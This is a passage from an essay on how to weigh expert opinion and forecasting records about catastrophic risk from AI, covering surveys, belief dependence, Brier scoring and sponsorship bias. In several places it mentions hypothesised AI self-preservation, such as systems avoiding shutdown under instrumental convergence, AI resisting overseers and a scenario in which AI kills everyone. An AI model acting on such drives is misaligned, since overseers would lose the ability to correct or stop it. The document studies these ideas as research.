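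Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many true answers to a field's main questions and can work out new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent researchers think of them. Nobody can show that they are a strong expert on whether AI will kill everyone, because nobody can check the answer yet. But a reader can reasonably expect anyone who offers a probability to show that they are at least a weak expert.

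### Four relevant skills

An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI draws on at least four kinds of knowledge, which people usually acquire in different careers.

| Skill | What it helps to judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems | What AI can do now and how fast it is improving | Whether a hostile AI could defeat an army |
| Knowing the arguments about misaligned goals | Why a capable system might resist its overseers | How often real training produces such a system |
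| Knowing the routes to mass death, such as biology, war and failing infrastructure | What it would take to kill billions of people | What AI will be able to do in ten years |
| Forecasting | How often trends continue and how much to trust a long argument | How to treat an event with no precedent |

It is hard to name anyone who has all four, and a gap in one can account for most of the uncertainty in an estimate. Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks there is a 60–80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, a 5–50% chance that it would then turn against people, and a 1–50% chance that it would then manage to kill them all. Multiplying these gives a 0.03–20% chance that all three happen. If the researcher's technical knowledge narrowed the first range to exactly 70%, the result would still be 0.035–17.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the other two questions, which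 a career in machine learning doesn't answer.

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Ballantyne calls people who judge matters outside their field "trespassers" and argues that recognising how common this is should make us more modest. Everyone who gives a probability of AI-caused extinction trespasses somewhere, including biologists and superforecasters. Trespassing is therefore a good reason to break an estimate into separate questions, rather than to dismiss it. Hinton's view deserves a lot of weight on whether neural networks can learn to deceive people, and much less on whether an engineered virus could reach every island.

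A group can have all four skills even if no single member does. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that groups with a wider range of relevant skills are less likely to accept a false claim, because their members can challenge it from more directions. Ten identical experts who each decide alone would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. But the benefit of varied skills depends on members using each other's criticism. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put experts and superforecasters in mixed teams, and neither group changed the other's views much.

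### Do the worried experts know more?

AI experts' lack of worry would count for less if they hadn't encountered the arguments for danger. Severin Field's paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested how well experts know those arguments. Field emailed the survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

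Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea, used in MIRI's argument, that AI systems with very different goals would have some of the same needs. A system whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do worse if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to avoid it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

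People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, but only about 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least roughly one respondent in seven accepted something close to its conclusion without knowing the term. Similarly, about 43% were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", which means fitting a model so that it makes as few errors as possible on its training examples, though most of them have presumably done this many times.

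Respondents who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger when respondents were asked whether we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest, but only about 25 respondents knew the term.

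The safety researchers may account for much of the pattern. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. They chose a career in which people learn the vocabulary and worry about the danger, and even ten such people among 111 can produce a modest correlation. The correlation would be more informative if calculated without them.

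Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether knowledge causes worry or worry leads people to learn more. Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning each respondent one of four readings. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on opinions. But each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people, about 22 per reading, reached the last third of the survey, so the experiment could have missed anything except a large effect.

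A longer presentation did change some minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who heads MIRI, argued for 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from around 50% to 70%, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

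| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Hearing the arguments can clearly make newcomers more concerned, at least for an evening, but it is less clear that they gained knowledge. Most of what they heard came from one skilled advocate, some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody asked them again a month later. Confidence also rose most among people who had known little beforehand, which is worrying because they had only an hour's introduction to a hard subject.

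Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the topic gave much the same estimates as people who knew little. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it probably included few beginners who weren't already worried. That may explain the apparent conflict with Field's result.

The best evidence about deeper study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's eight weeks of discussions in 2023, which left the sceptics' median estimate almost unchanged. Those sceptics had firm views from the start, so their responses don't show how undecided researchers would react. They do show that people can study the case for danger at length and remain unconvinced. To separate the two explanations properly, someone would have to randomly assign undecided researchers to weeks of reading from both sides, then ask for their estimates again a year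 later.

Both explanations are probably true to some extent. An expert's level of worry is therefore a bad measure of what they know. A better measure is whether they can state the other side's case. An unworried researcher who can explain instrumental convergence and say where it fails deserves more weight than one who has never encountered it. The same goes for a worried researcher who can explain why many colleagues aren't convinced.

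### Inside and outside the companies

Experts also differ in what they see at work. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews covered whether AI will take over AI research and perhaps set off an intelligence explosion through rapid self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

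The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that point through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One PhD student doubted that language models of the time could come up with an idea that changes a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched AI progress up close and had seen earlier arguments about its limits fail. They also discussed these scenarios regularly at work, and their leaders encouraged it. One participant said an academic who raises them risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", in a profession that has heard decades of broken promises about AI. But researchers who take the scenarios seriously tend to leave universities for the companies, which need to impress investors.

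Outsiders should move towards company researchers' view if those researchers are more confident because they have seen better systems, but not if the companies mainly attract people who were already confident. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know what the same people believed before they joined, and whether those who left have changed their minds. The four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path is, but they are too few to settle the question.

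Field and colleagues also didn't ask for the odds of extinction, so the divide shouldn't be read as a disagreement about that. Someone can expect AI to automate research soon and also expect the results to be wonderful. In Field's earlier survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, though fewer than twenty people from industry took part and most of them probably didn't work at the leading companies. A company researcher's inside view is useful for judging the speed of progress, but much less so for judging how a war or a pandemic would unfold.

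The sample has limits. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, while everyone from the companies was a research scientist, so part of the divide could reflect experience. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations or professional contacts. AI has also advanced a great deal since the interviews, so they are now more useful for understanding how the two groups form their opinions than for judging which group was right.

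### When a second expert adds weight

Goldman's second kind of evidence, agreement from other experts, is easy to count, but each extra expert strengthens it only by bringing some new information. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own testimony, even if the guru is usually right.

The general rule uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y mean that the first and second experts endorse it. The combined ratio is

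[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The odds of the claim after hearing both experts are the earlier odds multiplied by this number. If the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and the second expert's agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that present training methods will produce AI that resists shutdown. The first expert endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones, so their endorsement doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. The effect of the second expert's agreement depends on how that expert reached their view.

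| How the second expert agrees with the first | Second ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true | 1 | 33% |
| 90% of the time if the claim is true, 60% if it is false | 1.5 | 43% |
| Judges separately, and is as reliable as the first | 2 | 50% |

The differences grow quickly with the number of experts. If ten experts like the first judged separately and agreed, the reader would reach 99.6%, but if the other nine would have agreed with the first regardless, the reader should stay at 33%.

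### Copying and checking

Some philosophers think this rule is too strict. As Christensen and Lackey (2013), in *Introduction*, explain, Jennifer Lackey rejects the common assumption that several people's disagreement counts for more than one person's only if their beliefs are independent. (*When experts disagree* (2006) had already argued that Goldman's principle isn't true in general.)

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett presents and then answers Lackey's argument about two students in a logic exam, Beth and Chad. Chad copies Beth's answer. If he first checks her working, or at least considers whether she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right, even though he depends on her. If he copies blindly, his irrationality alone is enough reason to ignore him. Lackey therefore thinks we don't need a special rule that dependent opinions count for nothing.

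Barnett replies that the opinions of perfectly rational people can still be redundant. If millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which they never misapply, they will all give the same answer about any chicken, even if they have never met. A million of their opinions are therefore worth no more than one. A second opinion adds something only if, knowing the first, we still thought there was a real chance that it would differ.

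For example, suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without ever spoiling a correct answer. They agree whenever she is right (10 times in 12) and whenever he misses her mistake (once in 12). So when they agree, they are right 10 times out of 11, or 91%. That is higher than Beth's 83% alone but lower than the 96% that Barnett calculates for two students who are each right five times out of six and work independently.

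Goldman and Lackey are closer in practice than they seem. Goldman also gives extra weight to a second expert who agrees after checking the first one's reasons for flaws. He would call that expert partly independent, while Lackey would say that a dependent opinion can still count. On either view, the reader should ask whether the second expert would have noticed a mistake and said so.

### Shared teachers, funders and forums

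Barnett's chickens are a useful warning about AI risk because many worried researchers rely on the same argument, instrumental convergence. If that argument has a hidden flaw, they may all be wrong together, even if they have never spoken to each other. Their agreement strengthens the case only to the extent that they looked for the flaw and would have said so if they had found it.

Goldman points out that experts in one field are very often influenced by the same third person, so he doesn't think a layperson should assume by default that their views are independent. His caution is warranted for AI risk because many of the sources are connected. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the AI Impacts survey and the 2023 discussions. Field's survey and the 25 interviews share a first author, and both grew out of training programmes for AI safety researchers. David Krueger, who helped with the interviews,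 also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Bengio leads both international panels. Many of the people involved also read and write on the same few forums. These connections don't make anyone wrong, but they make five reports from this group weaker evidence than five independent ones.

Sceptics influence each other too. The academics in the interviews described a culture that rewards criticism and makes talk of an intelligence explosion embarrassing, and participants generally said that their colleagues largely shared their views. If many professors doubt the danger partly because their peers would laugh at them for worrying, their number is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason.

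A standard formula from statistics gives a feeling for the size of the effect. If n equally accurate experts make errors with an average correlation of c, their average estimate is about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and so are a thousand. Nobody has measured this correlation for estimates of AI risk, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. But once a reader has heard from a hundred people in one circle, a single well-informed person outside it can add more than the next nine hundred inside it.

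Agreement between two reliable people can be stronger evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Barnett shows that this happens when they have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area, or when they look for chances to disagree. In the 2023 discussions, for example, the worried group and the sceptics gave almost the same high probability of very capable AI by 2100. The two groups had spent weeks looking for points of disagreement, so this is better evidence than the same figure from either group alone, although both had read much of the same news about AI.

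By the same logic, a reader should take special notice when people disagree with their own circle, as when a safety researcher concludes that the danger is small or a longtime sceptic becomes alarmed. But among many thousands of researchers, a few will always change sides, and campaigners will publicise the ones who join theirs. One person's change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than a shift across a whole group that nobody selected for its opinions.

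## What a forecaster's track record can show

People who forecast AI risk have no track record on human extinction, but they do have records on nearer-term questions, such as whether AI would win gold in a mathematics competition by 2025. These records show fairly well who misjudged the speed of AI progress. It is less clear whether they show who is right about catastrophe, because predicting a test score and predicting a disaster may take different skills.

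### How to score a forecast

The standard measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for one question is

(p − o)²

The overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Squaring the gap makes confident mistakes expensive. It also rewards honesty, since forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they really believe. (Some studies add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every number.)

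Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction that came true, and humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about whose forecast is better. If one person puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, ten years of survival favour the second person's estimate by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.9999^10 / 0.99^10).

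Small probabilities are hard to check even on ordinary questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% on 100 unrelated questions has a 37% chance of seeing none of the events happen. If the true probability were 0.1% each time, the chance of seeing none would be 90%. So a hundred questions are too few to tell reliably whether someone's 1% should have been 0.1%. The two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed over probabilities of roughly this size (3% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI).

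Tournament questions also have clear-cut terms that real situations lack, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out. A forecaster who answers them well has shown skill at a narrower task than judging whether AI will end civilisation.

### Why expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy

The best-known evidence on experts' forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who now works with the Forecasting Research Institute. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who were paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. On average they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and those whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate.

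Tetlock later ran tournaments in which some people, the first superforecasters, stayed accurate for years. Most of the superforecasters on LEAP, the institute's current expert panel, earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of one such tournament. Murphy and colleagues note that the evidence of superforecasters' lasting skill comes from geopolitical questions. Skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), so a superforecaster's record on elections and wars is only indirect evidence of their skill at forecasting AI.

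### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI did better than both groups expected on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

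| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

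On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

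Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm.

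The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A weak link could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. But the record so far gives no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters.

### How much one gold medal proves

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% therefore gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gets (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, so by this measure both groups did very poorly, though the experts did slightly better.

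The experts gave AI winning gold a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better understanding of AI progress should now favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. If AI had not won gold, the ratio would have favoured the superforecasters by only about 1.07 to 1 (97.7% against 91.4%).

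A ratio of 3.7 is some evidence, but a few ordinary questions on which the superforecasters did better could cancel it. Multiplying it by the ratios for the other three AI results gives about 65, but this is valid only if the four results are independent. They probably all came from language models improving faster than nearly everyone expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

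A bigger test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question in the tournament about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of these people found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it, and they were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave a similar outcome a chance of 10% or more.

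| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
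| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were good at predicting test scores and much worse at predicting effects on the world. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these median forecasts is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

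This group underestimated how soon AI could help a novice make a biological weapon and overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology. It would be unfair to call them simply alarmist or complacent. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later, so one year's results did little to settle who is right about when such machines will arrive.

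### Forecasts for 2026

The time horizon is one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take human experts. If a model has an 80% time horizon of three hours, METR predicts that it will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert three hours.

In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than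 seven months of the year left.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, also underestimated AI progress the following year. In January 2026, she predicted that the 50% time horizon would grow from about 5 hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

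Small misses on this measure mean little, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 3.1-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The growth rate is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

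Time horizons also come from tasks whose results are easy to check. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record of forecasting AI's progress in coding and still be wrong about when AI will have good judgement.

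### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting site, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for a stricter question, which required AI to work independently.

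On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the LEAP survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The median expert in the survey had given AI only a 20% chance of such a result by 2030.

Yet the experts will probably score well on the 2027 question. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027 because of this rule, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If the question resolves "no", Mayland will score 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01. Someone who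 correctly expected AI to solve a problem by 2026, but said 70% without reading the rules, would score 0.49.

Mayland's other forecasts show that he wasn't just relying on a technicality. He gave 40% by 2030, twice the median expert's figure, mainly because he took seriously a statement by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. If Clay recognises the proof in time, Mayland will score 0.36 on that question and the median expert 0.64. Judging who understood AI therefore requires looking at each person's reasons as well as the official score.

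### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027, and in one of two endings AI kills everyone. The scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated predictions, but it doesn't give the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

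*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The paper judges most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace.

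The 65% depends partly on how the authors averaged. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published line, because that is what readers saw.

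FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had thought the AI 2027 scenario far-fetched, also reviewed it after a year. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds many "scarily close" parallels with real events, and its author moved his median date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. Some of the parallels are loose. For example, the scenario has the government sidelining individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027, which FutureSearch compares with the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic in 2026. A reviewer who accepts matches this loose can find them for almost any detailed story about AI and politics.

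Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have changed their forecasts several times. During 2025 they moved their dates for superhuman coders later, and in April 2026 they moved them about a year and a half earlier. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

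The same scenario was running at 65% of its predicted pace early in the year and five months ahead in November. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one averages many quantities and the later one concerns a single quantity that METR could only estimate roughly. The authors deserve credit for publishing both the slow grade and their model's failure. Good forecasters also change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but a reader scoring these forecasters should use each forecast as it stood on its date, not whichever version now looks best.

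### Warnings and reassurances that people remember

Sceptics often cite GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released that November without any obvious disaster. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos preview to about 40 organisations, after the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

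A claim that a model is too dangerous to release combines a claim about what the model can do with a claim about what would happen if everyone had it. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 tested the second claim, and the worst fears didn't come true. The flaws that Mythos found support Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities, but because access was restricted, nobody learned how much damage an open release would have done. Readers can still score any dated prediction that comes with the warning. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tested Mythos, estimated that competitors could develop similar abilities within six to eighteen months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

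Predictions of human-level AI have a long history of failure. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. These misses are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that today's forecasts are wrong, because today's forecasters can observe far more capable systems than Simon could.

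Confident claims about what AI can't do have failed too. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said of the Millennium problems, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious". OpenAI solved one fifteen months later. In January 2025 Hassabis had said that his company was close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half". He was strictly wrong, because the solution came about two months late and from a rival company, but his forecast was a much better guide than the Clay president's statement.

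Nobody can prove the president's "very far away" wrong, because it isn't a date, and the same is true of a campaigner's warning that disaster is coming "soon". A fair reader either excludes undated claims from both sides or interprets them equally strictly.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Many of the people who correctly expected rapid AI progress also warned of disaster, but their success in predicting progress is not enough to show that they are probably right about disaster.

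Someone with a good record on AI progress deserves more trust on when very capable AI will arrive. This matters for judging risk because some low estimates depend entirely on a late date. For example, a sceptic who put the risk at 1% because they thought superintelligence was a century away needs a new argument for that estimate once superintelligence seems close.

A correct prediction can also support the theory behind it. *AI 2027* predicted that training AI to write code would also make it good at hacking, and Anthropic's testers reported that Mythos's hacking abilities had emerged this way. That is better evidence about danger than a correct guess about a mathematics score would be.

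But many optimists also predicted fast progress. A reader might start with three possible views of AI and then observe fast progress.

| View | Probability before | Chance of fast progress on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast and leads to disaster | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Progress is fast and turns out well | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Progress is slow | 50% | 20% | 25% |

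The reader's probability of disaster rises from 20% to 30%, entirely because the slow view has become less likely. Among the fast views, disaster is still two-thirds as likely as a good outcome. To change that ratio, the reader needs evidence on a question where the pessimists and the optimists made different predictions, such as whether training makes capable models more or less honest.

The data also suggest that judgements about AI's capabilities and judgements about its danger are largely separate. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, who agreed about how capable it would become this century but disagreed about the danger. The forecasters Epoch AI reviewed predicted benchmark results well but real-world effects badly, and a catastrophe would be a real-world effect. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship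 with their risk estimates.

A forecaster's record of predicting AI capabilities should affect a reader's view of when the danger could arrive much more than their view of how an encounter with superintelligence would end. Similarly, a sceptic who correctly predicted that driverless cars or AI companions would spread slowly has shown good judgement about adoption, but hasn't shown that superintelligence would be safe.

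### How to score a pundit

Few pundits enter forecasting tournaments, but a reader can still build a rough record of a pundit's predictions. It should include every prediction the pundit made over some period that had a date and an outcome a stranger could check. Lists that fans or opponents compile usually contain only the hits or only the misses.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024 and published a reason for each verdict. It counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% if partial hits count as half. Its ten predictions from 2025 did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

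A 53% hit rate would be useless for coin flips, but most of these predictions concerned unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year. Predicting that nothing unusual would happen could also have scored well, though, so the right comparison is with what a simple rule would have achieved on the same questions. If B is the pundit's Brier score and B₀ is the score of the simple rule, then

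skill = 1 − B / B₀

Suppose a pundit names ten surprising events, gives each an 80% chance, and sees four of them happen. The pundit's Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.40. If such events normally happen 20% of the time, always forecasting 20% would score (4 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.04) / 10, or 0.28. Lower Brier scores are better, so the pundit did worse than this simple rule. The pundit's skill score is 1 − 0.40 / 0.28, or about −0.43, where a positive score would mean beating the rule. A newspaper could still write a flattering profile of the pundit by reporting only the four hits.

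If the pundit had said 40% each time, the score would have been 0.24 and the skill about +0.14. The pundit was quite good at picking events but far too confident. Many pundits give no probabilities, so a reader can only compare their hit rate, here 40%, with the normal 20%. Ten claims are too few for a firm verdict, because someone picking such events at random would get four or more right about 12% of the time.

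## Incentives and conflicts of interest

When track records can't settle an argument, people often turn to motives. Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, campaign groups of exaggerating it to raise money, and governments of playing it down for the sake of growth. Any of these accusations could be true without anyone lying, because a person with a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in what an assessment concludes, may ask the questions most likely to produce a welcome answer and stop looking once they have it.

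### What drug studies show about sponsors

Nobody has measured how much interests distort estimates of AI risk, but researchers have measured a similar effect in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

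| How much more often company-sponsored studies... | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| found that the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| reported favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| had a low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| drew conclusions that matched their own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

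If 60 out of 100 independent studies find that a treatment works, the first ratio implies that about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies will. That is a large shift, but about four-fifths of the favourable sponsored studies would have been favourable without sponsorship. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies may mostly test treatments they expect to work. The results on harms are closer to the question about AI, but their interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship matters.

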